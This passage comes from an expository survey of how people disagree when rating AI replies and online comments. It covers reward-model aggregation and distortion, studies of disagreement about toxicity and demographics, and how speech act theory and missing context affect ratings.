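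Using comparisons still leaves the problem of measuring one person's feelings against another's. The calculation above assumed that everyone has the same sharpness. If some people are more decisive than others, their consistent choices will look like strong feelings, and they'll influence the score more than people who care just as much but choose less consistently.

### Different populations, identical data

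Even unlimited comparisons can't always show which reply people value more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that for any method that learns one score per reply from anonymous comparisons, there is some population for which the method ranks replies in the wrong order by average value.

Suppose half of all people strongly prefer reply A and the other half strongly prefer reply B, so each reply wins 50% of the comparisons. If instead nobody cares which reply they get and everyone picks at random, each reply also wins 50%. A reward model gives A and B equal scores in both cases, even though giving everybody A would upset half the people in the first case and nobody in the second.

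A developer could tell these populations apart by asking each person twice, because only people in the divided population would reliably repeat their answers. More generally, Halpern and colleagues report that under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out which types of people a population contains, and in what proportions. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) reports that one comparison per person isn't enough to recover even the average utility (how much people value something, on average). A dataset should therefore record which answers came from the same person, even if it doesn't include names.

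That information matters even more to a developer who doesn't want to maximise the mean. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply that everyone values at 2 with one that half the people value at 3 and the other half at 1. Both have a mean of 2, but someone who cares about fairness might prefer the first, for example by multiplying people's values together instead of adding them, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. Shirali and colleagues object that people's choices don't provide enough information for such rules, because adding a constant to all of one person's values changes none of that person's choices but can change who counts as worst off. This is a good reason to distrust fairness calculations based only on comparisons, though it doesn't show that the mean is fair.

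Cycles are a different kind of problem, because here the scores can't even reproduce the choices. Suppose there are three equally large groups, and each has a perfectly consistent ranking of three replies:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | A | B | C |
| Two | B | C | A |
| Three | C | A | B |

Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters compare texts A, B and C. Groups one and three prefer A to B, groups one and two prefer B to C, and groups two and three prefer C to A. Each majority is 2 to 1, which under the Bradley-Terry formula requires a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, between the two scores. A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best-fitting model gives all three texts the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, just as it would if no rater had any preference among them.

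*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites studies that observed cycles in strategic games and in human preference data. These examples don't show how often a chatbot's replies form a cycle. Measuring that would require many people to compare every pair in the same set of replies.

### The "mythical" user

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe a reward model's single score as representing the preferences of a "mythical" user whose values would best explain everybody's pooled choices. They then ask how badly real users could fare, on average, with a chatbot trained to please that user.

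Their measure is distortion. Each person values each reply somewhere between 0 and 1, and chooses by a Bradley-Terry rule with sharpness β. For a given population,

distortion = average value of the best available option / average value of what the method picks

The distortion of a method is the largest ratio, over all possible populations, of what people could have had to what they get. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that in the worst case people get half of what they could have had.

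Some loss is unavoidable if each person makes only one comparison. In the worst case, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

To see why, suppose that people would choose a reply they value at 1 over a reply they value at 0 in 99% of cases. This corresponds to a β of about 4.6 and a D of about 2.34. Now suppose there are many replies, one of which is special. About 19% of people value the special reply at 1 and the others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special reply at 0 and the others at 0.1. The special reply has an average value of 0.19 and each of the others has an average of 0.08, so it is about 2.3 times as good. Yet it wins only 50% of its comparisons, because the 19% who strongly prefer it are offset by the 81% who slightly prefer the others. Every other pair is also split 50–50, so the special reply can't be identified from the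 data.

Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, a method that works directly from head-to-head win rates instead of giving each reply a score. Their results also depend on whether the chatbot has to stay close to its starting point, as it usually does in practice:

| Method | Chatbot can change freely | Chatbot must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
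| Nash learning | Exactly D | Exactly D |
| RLHF | At most D², and at least about β when β is large | Can grow exponentially with β |

At a β of 4.6, Nash learning guarantees people at least 43% of the best possible average value. For RLHF with a chatbot that can change freely, the upper limit of D² is about 5.5, so the guarantee is only 18%.

The exponential result depends on a mismatch between the replies that raters compare and the replies that the chatbot can give. Suppose raters mostly see replies A and B matched against a very popular reply C, and both nearly always lose. B loses slightly less often because a tiny minority loves it, so it gets a higher score than A, even though the majority values A somewhat and B not at all. This mistake matters only when C is too far from what the chatbot normally writes, because training then pushes the chatbot towards B. If the developer doesn't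 draw the two replies in each pair independently, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

These are worst cases, found by searching for the most awkward population mathematically possible. Ordinary disagreement may cause far less distortion. In the Pell Grant example with a sharpness of 10, picking A instead of B gives a distortion of 0.92/0.80 = 1.15, compared with an upper limit of about 25 for RLHF. Nash learning would also pick A, since A wins the head-to-head vote, so its better guarantee would not help the low-income students.

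Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured distortion using people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, trained on those comparisons, and used held-out ratings to calculate how much people would have enjoyed the result. For the worst-served group, Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28, and a method that took account of group membership reduced it to 1.08. A loss of this size matters, but it is much smaller than one might expect from the worst-case formulas. Choosing among four coffees also has low stakes compared with a decision such as who gets into college.

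### Can a reward model tell a divided choice from a unanimous one?

A reward model could show that people disagree about which of two replies is better by giving the replies similar scores. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models do this.

Researchers took two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies, and used them to train reward models built on Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. They then measured how strongly each model favoured one reply over the other in 500 pairs it hadn't seen. On the MultiPref dataset, a model trained on majority votes gave its preferred reply an average win probability of 79% where the raters agreed and 80% where they disagreed about which reply was better. The average was lower, at 66%, for pairs that most raters had called a tie. The model's win probabilities therefore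 reflected some close calls, but not disagreement between raters who preferred different replies.

Training on every individual vote didn't solve the problem, although majority votes had seemed a likely cause because they hide how divided the raters were. The model became less confident about everything, including the pairs on which raters agreed.

Another test compares a pair of responses that sharply divided the raters with a pair on which they agreed. A model whose scores reflect disagreement should usually show a smaller score gap for the divided pair. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority votes did so only 46% of the time and the model trained on all votes 44%, both slightly below the 50% expected by chance. On the other dataset, HelpSteer2, the figures were 48% and 49%.

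This was a practical failure, not a consequence of the Borda theorem, because a model with enough data and the freedom to score every pair correctly would have learned the 50–50 splits. Perhaps reward models fail here because they rely on features such as length and detail, which often predict the winning reply but are poor predictors of whether some people will hate that reply. The models were also small by the standards of 2026, and larger ones may be better at spotting controversial replies.

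Even if a larger model could detect disagreement, it would have no good way to represent it in a single score. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. A 60–40 split gives a gap of ln 1.5, about 0.41. The gap is the same whether everyone slightly prefers the same reply, or 60% of people strongly prefer one reply and 40% strongly prefer the other. Methods that learn a spread of scores for each reply are meant to distinguish these two cases.

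### When the single score is right

The single score's meaning is clearest in the case the Bradley-Terry model was built for, where everyone agrees on the value of each reply and their choices differ only at random. With enough data, the scores then recover those shared values, apart from an arbitrary constant and a choice of units.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the score also ranks replies by their mean value when people differ, if their departures from the mean have the same random spread for every reply and are independent from one reply to the next. The spread must also satisfy a technical condition, which ordinary bell curves do. Suppose two explanations of photosynthesis have mean values of 0.7 and 0.5, and individual tastes vary around each mean with a standard deviation of 0.2. About 76% of people will prefer the better explanation, and the reward model will rank it first.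 The theorem doesn't cover the Pell Grant example, because opinions about leaving out the grant vary far more than opinions about mentioning it, and the same people depart from both means.

A score can also predict a vote correctly even if it would be a poor estimate of the mean reaction. A forum that wants to hide comments if more than half its members would object needs to know what share would object, not how strongly. Similarly, a developer who wants replies that most people find acceptable may deliberately choose the Borda count, provided that the comparisons include a sensible mix of alternative replies.

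When nearly everyone agrees, it hardly matters which summary a developer uses. If nineteen of twenty people rate a threat 90 for offensiveness and one rates it 0, the mean is 85.5, the median and the most common answer are both 90, and a majority vote would label the threat offensive.

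## How far do people disagree, and does their background explain it?

Estimates of how often people disagree about a text vary widely, partly because researchers measure agreement differently and collect different texts.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high even when the raters disagree about which comments are toxic. If two moderators each flag 10 of the same 100 comments as toxic, but never the same ones, they still agree on 80% of the comments because neither flagged the other 80.

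Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 when raters always agree, and about 0 when they agree no more than they would if their ratings were shuffled randomly among the texts. The two moderators disagree on 20% of comments. If each had flagged 10% at random, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%, so their alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.18, or about −0.11. On a five-point scale, researchers usually treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a larger disagreement than ratings of 1 and 2.

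### Harsh raters and opposite rankings

A low alpha doesn't show why people disagree. For that, it helps to divide each rating into parts:

rating = overall average + effect of the text + severity of the rater + interaction + noise

The effect of the text is how much worse people in general find it than the average text. Severity is how much harsher a rater is than other raters across all the texts. The interaction is how much more (or less) a text bothers a rater than you would expect from the text's effect and the rater's severity. Noise is the part of the rating that would change if the same person rated the same text again.

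Suppose people rate how offensive two posts are, from 0 to 100. In one, somebody swears about their mosquito bites. In the other, somebody says they don't like Black doctors.

| Rater | Mosquito bites | Black doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 60 |
| Ben | 40 | 80 |
| Carl | 60 | 20 |

Ben is harsher than Ana by the same amount on every post, so subtracting 20 from his ratings makes them match hers exactly. Carl's average rating is the same as Ana's, but he ranks the posts in the opposite order, so correcting for harshness can't make the two agree. If each post gets a single score, the resulting order will be wrong for at least one of them.

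Severity matters less for reward models, because a rater who compares two replies applies the same severity to both. If two people choose different replies, the cause must be interaction or noise. Researchers have to ask the same people again to separate the two. When Abercrombie and colleagues did this with disputed texts, people contradicted their own earlier labels almost as often as they contradicted other people's, so much of the apparent disagreement about such texts may be noise.

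### Toxic comments

Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) ran the largest study of disagreement about toxicity, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They recruited 17,280 people in the United States, each of whom rated 20 comments on a scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Five people rated each of the 107,620 comments, which came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan.

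All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments. This is a strict test, since even if each person had a 68% chance of giving a comment's usual rating, all five would do so on only 15% of comments. Ratings were widely split, with a variance of 3 or more, on about 7.5% of comments. This happens, for example, when two people call a comment not at all toxic and the other three call it slightly, very and extremely toxic. When all five considered a comment toxic, they chose identical categories for it, such as "insult" or "threat", only 0.4% of the time.

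Background made some difference. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of calling a random comment toxic that other raters had. If other raters flagged 30% of comments, LGBTQ+ raters would flag about 41%. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people who considered religion very important as for people who considered it unimportant. They were 1.48 times as high for people who had been targets of toxic content as for people who hadn't, but only 0.78 times as high for people who had seen others targeted as for people who hadn't. Men and women didn't differ significantly, and neither did conservatives and liberals.

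These odds average over all kinds of comment, so they measure severity. Kumar and colleagues also tested something close to a severity correction. They used Perspective's score to predict which comments each person would rather not see, first with one cut-off for everybody and then with one for each person. Accuracy rose from 37% to 68%, which the paper reports as an 86% improvement. But the common cut-off was a weak baseline. About two thirds of the comments it removed were ones people didn't mind, so removing nothing would have been more accurate. Some of the gain may also come from fitting the cut-offs to chance variation, since there were only 20 ratings per person.

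Cut-offs for demographic groups helped much less. Using a separate cut-off for each age group raised accuracy to 44%, while using separate ones for liberals, independents and conservatives left it at 37%. People seem to differ in severity far more within these groups than between them. Even personal cut-offs were wrong about a third of the time, and interaction and noise could account for many of those errors.

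### Beliefs about racism and swearing

A group that is no harsher than average overall can still react differently to particular kinds of text. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts: five that were prejudiced against Black people, five in African American English, and five that contained harmless swearing. The raters also answered questionnaires about their beliefs.

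Conservatives rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37) but the swearing as more offensive (0.17). In a second study, where 173 people rated 571 posts with six raters per post, conservatives also found posts in African American English more offensive. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out, which may be why Kumar and colleagues found no overall gap between conservatives and liberals.

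This is an interaction, but it may be less extreme than Ana and Carl's. A conservative could mind racism a little less than a liberal does, and swearing a little more, and still think racism is much worse than swearing. Sap and colleagues report differences between groups, but not how many individuals ranked the posts in opposite orders.

Beliefs predicted ratings better than race or gender did. The strongest predictor for the anti-Black posts was a scale of racist beliefs. People who scored higher on it tended to find the posts less racist, and the correlation of −0.57 means the scale accounts for about a third of the variation in people's average ratings. Part of this relationship is almost built in, because people are unlikely to call a statement racist if they agree with it. The scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities, and one of the posts said that anti-Black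 racism "isn't that big of a deal".

### Members and non-members of the targeted group

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that members of a group are often less sensitive than outsiders to remarks about it. In the study, 828 people in the United States rated 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups, scoring from 1 to 5 how toxic each would be to the group it was about. Three members of that group and three non-members rated each statement.

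The researchers also tested the effect of context. They had the language model GPT-4o write two imaginary Reddit threads around each statement, one hostile and one innocent, each with an earlier comment and a reply. Members of the targeted groups checked whether the threads were realistic. About 85% of the threads passed, adding 4,302 posts with context for a total of 6,822.

Members and non-members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of posts. Overall, it was more common for non-members to call a post toxic when members didn't than the other way round, but the pattern depended on the group:

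| Group | Alpha | Non-members compared with members | Main effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.32 | More often missed harm | Fewer toxic verdicts |
| Black | 0.32 | More often saw extra harm | More toxic verdicts |
| Jewish | 0.41 | More often saw extra harm | Fewer toxic verdicts |
| Latino | 0.34 | Roughly balanced | Fewer toxic verdicts |
| LGBTQ+ | 0.30 | More often saw extra harm | Fewer toxic verdicts |
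| Mexican | 0.40 | Roughly balanced | Fewer toxic verdicts |
| Muslim | 0.34 | Roughly balanced | More toxic verdicts |
| Women | 0.47 | More often saw extra harm | More toxic verdicts |

Context reduced disagreement between group members and non-members about posts on Asian and Black people, but increased it for the other six groups, mostly because non-members missed more of the harm that members saw. The share of posts judged toxic was 40% both with and without context, so shifts toward "toxic" must have roughly offset shifts away from it. The contexts are also artificial, because GPT-4o was told to make each statement look either hateful or innocent, and real threads are often less clear.

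Chance could explain most of the 27.5% disagreement, because two panels of three people will sometimes reach different verdicts even if they come from the same population. Suppose 60% of posts split raters evenly, everyone agrees on the rest, and 40% of all ratings are "toxic". Alpha is then 1 − 0.30/0.48, or about 0.38, which is in the middle of the range in the table. Two random panels would reach opposite majority verdicts on half of the disputed posts, or 30% of all posts. If opinion varies more smoothly from post to post, they would do so on about 23% of all posts.

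The direction of the disagreement is better evidence that membership matters, because chance alone would make non-members miss harm about as often as they saw harm that members didn't. The practical effect looks small, though. Suvarna and colleagues trained a language model to predict members' verdicts. It was right on 75.2% of test posts when trained on members' ratings, 72.3% when trained on non-members' ratings, and 74.9% when trained on both. The gap between 75.2% and 74.9% is two of the 669 test posts.

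*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) compared African American and LGBTQ raters with a control group on more than 25,000 comments and also found differences in both directions. Many of the comments the groups disagreed about were political.

### Unsafe chatbots

Few datasets have enough ratings per text to show how opinion is divided. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) is an exception. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful, all rated by the same 123 Americans. After the researchers removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had 104 ratings. A companion set contains 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the United States and India.

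Raters answered questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and other problems, and a "yes" to any of them counted as an "unsafe" verdict. A third of the verdicts on the 350 conversations were "unsafe" and just over 60% were "safe". In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of conversations. In nearly all of these, the experts called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe.

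The public may well be more lenient than the experts, but the voting rule also contributes to the difference in their verdicts. If 50 of the 104 raters think a conversation is unsafe, the majority verdict is still "safe".

The choice of measure also changes which group in the dataset appears to agree most. Latine raters agreed with one another most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, while White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. Raters who call nearly every conversation safe will have large majorities on most of them, but like the two moderators, they may not agree on which few are unsafe.

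### Why do people prefer different replies?

Safety isn't the main thing that people disagree about when they compare chatbot replies. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs where raters preferred different replies, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. These made up 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and classified the likely causes, with some pairs having more than one:

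| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Limits of the chatbot's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Whether to answer or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
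| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

Most of these causes don't involve a mistake. For example, one user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which is database software. One reply described itself as a reliable, scalable server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for instructions. Both are reasonable readings of the request, and asking the user would reveal which one they meant, but collecting more ratings wouldn't.

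The percentages are rough because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the text instead of asking the raters. Two replies nearly always differ in length, so it's easy to blame length for a disagreement about something else. The researchers also agreed only moderately with each other on the causes, with a chance-corrected score of just under 0.6. Still, matters of style appear often enough in both datasets that carelessness probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement.

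### Do demographic groups predict individual reactions?

A real difference between two groups' average ratings can be of little help in predicting any one person's rating. In the first study by Sap and colleagues, Black raters gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters gave them 3.59. If both sets of ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white rater only 58% of the time. A developer who gave each group its own score could therefore still miss most of the disagreement.

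The ecological fallacy is treating a group's average as a fact about its members. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps to predict individual ratings. They trained a model with a separate output for each of 5,002 people from the study by Kumar and colleagues. They then added parts to the model that were shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they also assigned people to groups at random.

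The real groups worked no better than the random ones. For women, the model scored 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups, where 100 is perfect. Gender may still matter, because the model had already learned from about 22 ratings per person, and those ratings may already contain whatever information gender would have added.

A later experiment also tested predictions for people whose ratings were not in the training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) combined five datasets on intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment, with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people. They trained Llama 3 to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text plus the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text plus the person's ID number.

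When the training data included other ratings by the same people, demographics improved the model's predictions a little and ID numbers improved them much more. For new people, demographics made almost no difference. The small improvement for familiar raters came mainly from those with an unusual combination of traits. If only one rater is a Black woman in her sixties with a graduate degree, that description works like an ID number, and the model can learn her habits without learning anything about Black women or older people in general.

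Larger models that rely on what they have already learned about groups don't seem to do better. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, gave 23 language models a demographic profile and asked them to judge texts as someone with that profile would. The profiles moved predictions towards the real ratings of majority groups and away from those of minority groups, most strongly for offensiveness.

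The same paper has an example of how much a group average can hide. Four men and four women rated a Reddit comment about abortion laws from 1 to 5 for offensiveness. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both averages are 2.5, but the women disagreed with one another far more than the men did. (With four people in each group, the difference in spread could easily be chance.)

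Even groups that behave alike on average contain people who disagree. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 550 people, mostly from the United States and the United Kingdom, to choose between two courses of action in everyday dilemmas. Ten people judged each of 2,262 scenarios. People in England, the United States and elsewhere favoured the more empathetic action at the same rate, 42% of the time in each group. One of the larger gaps was between people aged 18 to 34, at 47%, and those aged 45 to 54, at 41%. Yet the ten raters disagreed with one another on many scenarios.

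These averages, like the overall odds for conservatives and liberals, can hide differences over particular dilemmas. Two groups could each choose empathy 42% of the time but in different scenarios. The stable averages therefore rule out only large general differences between the groups.

The findings on group membership conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different kinds of comments. Orlikowski and colleagues used a broad mix, and they expect group membership to matter more for comments about the groups themselves, the kind Suvarna and colleagues studied. For most other texts, a few of a person's own past ratings predict their reaction better than their demographic profile does.

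### Which texts do people agree about?

People agree most about texts at the extremes. In a pilot study, Kumar and colleagues had 200 people rate 800 comments, with 80 from each tenth of Perspective's scale:

| Perspective score | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 76% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 65% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 65% |
| Above 0.9 | 80% |

The researchers wanted to study disagreement, so they weighted their main dataset towards middling comments. A fifth came from the 0.7 to 0.8 band and only a twentieth from below 0.1. Applying the pilot's agreement rates to that mix gives an average agreement of 72%. The average would have been 88% if nine in ten comments had come from the lowest band, as they might on a friendly forum, and the rest had been spread evenly over the other bands.

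Easy cases raise alpha too. Suppose two raters disagree on 30 of 100 comments and each calls half of them toxic. Their agreement is 70% and their alpha is 0.40. If we add 900 comments that both consider harmless, such as holiday greetings, agreement rises to 97% and alpha to 0.68, even though the raters still disagree on the same 30 comments.

Harmless comments also account for nearly all the unanimous ratings in the main dataset. The typical rating was "not at all toxic" for 53% of comments, and all five raters agreed on 28% of those. These unanimous comments make up about 15% of the dataset, the same as the share of all unanimous comments. Some harmless comments contained swearing, such as "holy shit, you are perfect!", which all five raters rated "not at all toxic" and Perspective scored at 0.83.

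People can also agree closely about what someone should do. In one scenario from the study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, a person has five minutes left to book a cheap trip to Iceland. All ten raters advised checking their work schedule and savings first, even if it meant losing the deal. But the researchers had told the language model that wrote the scenarios to make some clear-cut and others ambiguous, so these instructions partly determined the proportion that people agreed on.

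An agreement figure therefore applies only to texts with a similar mix of easy and hard cases. For example, raters may agree on 97% of all comments on a forum, but if its moderators see only reported comments, agreement on those could be closer to 70%.

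## What does a rater miss when a sentence is shown alone?

Raters can agree about a sentence and still all be wrong if they lack the same information. Perspective's raters, for example, read each comment without the conversation around it. Philosophers of language have worked out in some detail what such a reader misses, and psychologists have measured part of it.

### Words, acts and effects

Speech act theory began with the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures appeared after his death as *How to Do Things with Words* (1962). Austin noticed that many sentences don't describe anything. Someone who says "I bet you ten pounds it rains" is making a bet, not reporting one. He came to think that speech in general is a kind of action, and he separated three parts of it:

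- The locutionary act is saying certain words with a certain meaning.
- The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as asking, warning or apologising.
- The perlocutionary effects are what the words bring about in other people, such as fear, laughter or a change of plan.

Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, use the standard example "Can you pass the salt?" This is literally a question about someone's ability, but the illocutionary act is a request. The perlocutionary effect, if all goes well, is that someone passes the salt.

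Perspective's definition of toxicity combines rudeness, which is largely a matter of what the author is doing, with an effect, making someone leave a discussion. A rater who sees only the words has to guess both what the author is doing and what effect it will have.

An illocutionary act can fail even when the speaker gets every word right. The requirements it must meet to succeed are its felicity conditions. A wedding guest who says "I now pronounce you married" marries nobody, because the guest has no authority to do so. Austin called this a misfire. Someone who promises to repay a loan but doesn't intend to has still made a promise, though an insincere one, which Austin called an abuse.

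Some acts also require the hearer to understand what the speaker is doing. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) quotes a conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies with a puzzled "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". In Clark and Brennan's view, Alan had until then uttered a question without managing to ask her anything.

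The American philosopher John Searle turned Austin's requirements into something like a checklist. To make a promise, you must be talking about your own future action. The hearer must want you to do it, and it mustn't be obvious that you would do it anyway. You must intend to do it, and your words must count as taking on an obligation. If the hearer dreads the action, the same words can be a threat.

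"I'll be there at nine" can therefore be at least three different acts:

| Situation | Act | If the speaker doesn't turn up |
|---|---|---|
| A nurse answers a patient who is afraid of being alone | Promise | The nurse has let the patient down |
| A man answers a former partner who has told him to stay away | Threat | She is relieved |
| A train passenger checks the timetable and texts a colleague | Prediction | The passenger was mistaken |

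A rater can't tell from the five words which act the sentence performs, where "there" is, or whether "nine" means morning or night.

### Hints and quotations

Speakers also imply things that they don't say, which Paul Grice called conversational implicature. He explained it by assuming that people in a conversation are trying to cooperate. In *Changing Ideas about Reference*, Clark and Bangerter (2004) summarise his maxims as giving enough information but not too much, having evidence for what one says, being relevant, and being orderly. Hearers rely on speakers to do this. Suppose a reference for a head chef says only that she is punctual and has lovely handwriting. The reader assumes that the writer would have mentioned her cooking if it were good, and concludes that it isn't, whereas the same sentence in a reference for a calligraphy teacher would be praise.

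*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) is a test built from 300 everyday questions whose implications change with the situation. One is "Have you done your homework?" The paper's default interpretation, for a reader with no context, is that the speaker wants to know. A father who asks his daughter this while she is playing a video game means that she should stop and do it. From a panicked student to classmates, the question means that the student hasn't finished. A teaching assistant who asks it just after noticing that they posted the wrong assignment is expressing regret.

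People who read a short description of the situation usually agreed on the implication. On a set of 400 harder examples, the average person chose the consensus answer about 88% of the time. That figure somewhat overstates how often people agree, because Arai and Ren kept only examples on which at least four of five people had agreed.

Quotation causes a different problem. Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Pigs are clever" uses the word "pigs" to talk about animals, while "'Pigs' has four letters" mentions it to talk about the word. A person who writes "A man on the bus told my mother to go back where she came from" repeats the man's insult to complain about it. Quotation marks can show the difference, but people often leave them out online.

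### "Keep the hell out"

*Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the comment "Keep the hell out". A moderator who sees it alone will probably consider it hostile. But the comment is a film title, given in reply to the post "What was the title of that 'hell out' movie?", and the lack of quotation marks around it makes it easier to misread.

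| | Comment alone | Comment after the question |
|---|---|---|
| What the words do | Tell someone to stay away | Name a film |
| Illocutionary act | An order | An answer |
| Likely effect | Somebody feels unwelcome | Somebody learns the title |

The moderator's first reading was reasonable. The words have the grammatical form of an order, "the hell" makes an order angrier, and comment sections contain many angry orders. Asking more people wouldn't help. If ten raters saw the comment alone and all called it toxic, its label would be 1.0, and their agreement would make the label look unusually trustworthy.

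One earlier post is enough to correct this mistake, although in the researchers' data the previous post seldom reversed a judgment so completely. Raters need more than the thread to correct other mistakes. Xenos and colleagues point out that an actor in a play about a murder may say things that would be illegal elsewhere, and that people buy tickets to hear them. A rater who read a transcript of the whole scene wouldn't know that the speaker was acting unless the transcript was labelled as a play.

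### The argument against context-free rating

Examples like this one support a general argument:

1. The offence or harm that a rating should measure belongs to what a person does with words, not to the words themselves.
2. What a person does with words depends on the context.
3. A rater who sees only the words doesn't have that context.
4. So the rating measures something else.

A rating of a sentence shown alone measures how the words affect a stranger who supplies a default context. People can't react to "I'll be there at nine" without interpreting it, so they imagine a likely speaker and occasion, usually without noticing. Their rating reflects a real reaction to a situation they have partly made up.

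Let R(w, c) be the reaction to words w in context c. The developer wants R(w, c) for the context c in which someone wrote the words. The rater provides R(w, d), where d is the context the rater assumes by default. The two are equal whenever the context makes no difference or the rater guesses it correctly. When they differ, collecting more ratings makes the estimate of R(w, d) more precise but does not remove the difference.

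Raters may also imagine different contexts for the same sentence. Suppose seven of ten raters imagine that a comment is banter between friends and rate it harmless, while three imagine a quarrel between strangers and rate it nasty. All ten might agree that the comment is harmless between friends and nasty between strangers, but its label of 0.3 would look like a disagreement about how much rudeness is acceptable. Some of the disagreement in rating datasets could therefore come from differences in the contexts raters imagined rather than in their values.

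A model that sees only the words has the same problem, even with perfect labels. Suppose it scores a thousand messages that say "I'll be there at nine", of which 990 are ordinary arrangements and ten are threats. The messages are identical, so they must all get the same score. The best estimate of the probability that each is a threat is 0.01, which is accurate on average but doesn't help find the ten. Among a thousand such messages that frightened people had taken to the police, perhaps 600 would be threats, so the best score for the same words would be 0.6.

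This is a form of hidden context, but in context-free rating both the rater and the model lack the missing information. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the raters at least knew which question they were answering.

### Addressees and overhearers

Someone who reads a stranger's conversation is in much the same position as someone who overhears one. The classic experiment on overhearing is by the psychologists Michael Schober and Herbert Clark (1989). One person described a set of abstract shapes so that a partner could put matching cards in the same order, and the pair did this over several rounds. Overhearers tried to arrange the cards as well. They heard every word but couldn't speak. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication*, give the results:

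| Listener | Cards placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Partner in the conversation | Nearly all |
| Overhearer from the start, first round | About 80% |
| Overhearer from the start, fourth round | About 90% |
| Overhearer who began listening in the third round | 68% to 73% |

The late overhearers did worst even when they could stop and restart the recording, so the pace of the conversation can't have been their only difficulty.

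This is partly because partners can ask questions and invent shorthand as they go. Clark and Bangerter describe an earlier experiment in which a speaker first called one figure "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, after a few rounds, just "the martini". Descriptions shrank like this only when the partner could respond, and stayed long when speakers talked to a tape recorder.

Clark and his colleagues explain this with common ground, the information that people in a conversation take themselves to share. Speakers choose words to suit what particular listeners know, which Clark and Murphy (1982), in *Audience design in meaning and reference*, call audience design. Someone who starts listening late hears "the martini" without the shared information that made it clear to somebody else. A rater who sees one comment from the middle of a long thread has even less context.

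Outsiders can still understand much of a pair's private language. In *Idiosyncratic but not opaque*, Boyce, Prystawski and colleagues showed people a single exchange from a similar game played by text message and asked which of 12 pictures it was about. These readers were right 62% of the time, against 8% for guessing. How well they understood an exchange depended more on the picture than on how long the players had been talking.

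The researchers then chose ten games with especially idiosyncratic descriptions and showed people every exchange from one game. Reading the exchanges in their original order rather than shuffled multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. Having played in the game multiplied the odds by about another 4.4. If someone reading shuffled exchanges had a 50% chance of identifying a picture, someone reading them in order would have roughly a 69% chance, and a player 91%. Players may have tried harder, as Boyce and colleagues warn. But if effort doesn't fully explain the gap, showing raters the whole thread would recover only part of what they miss.

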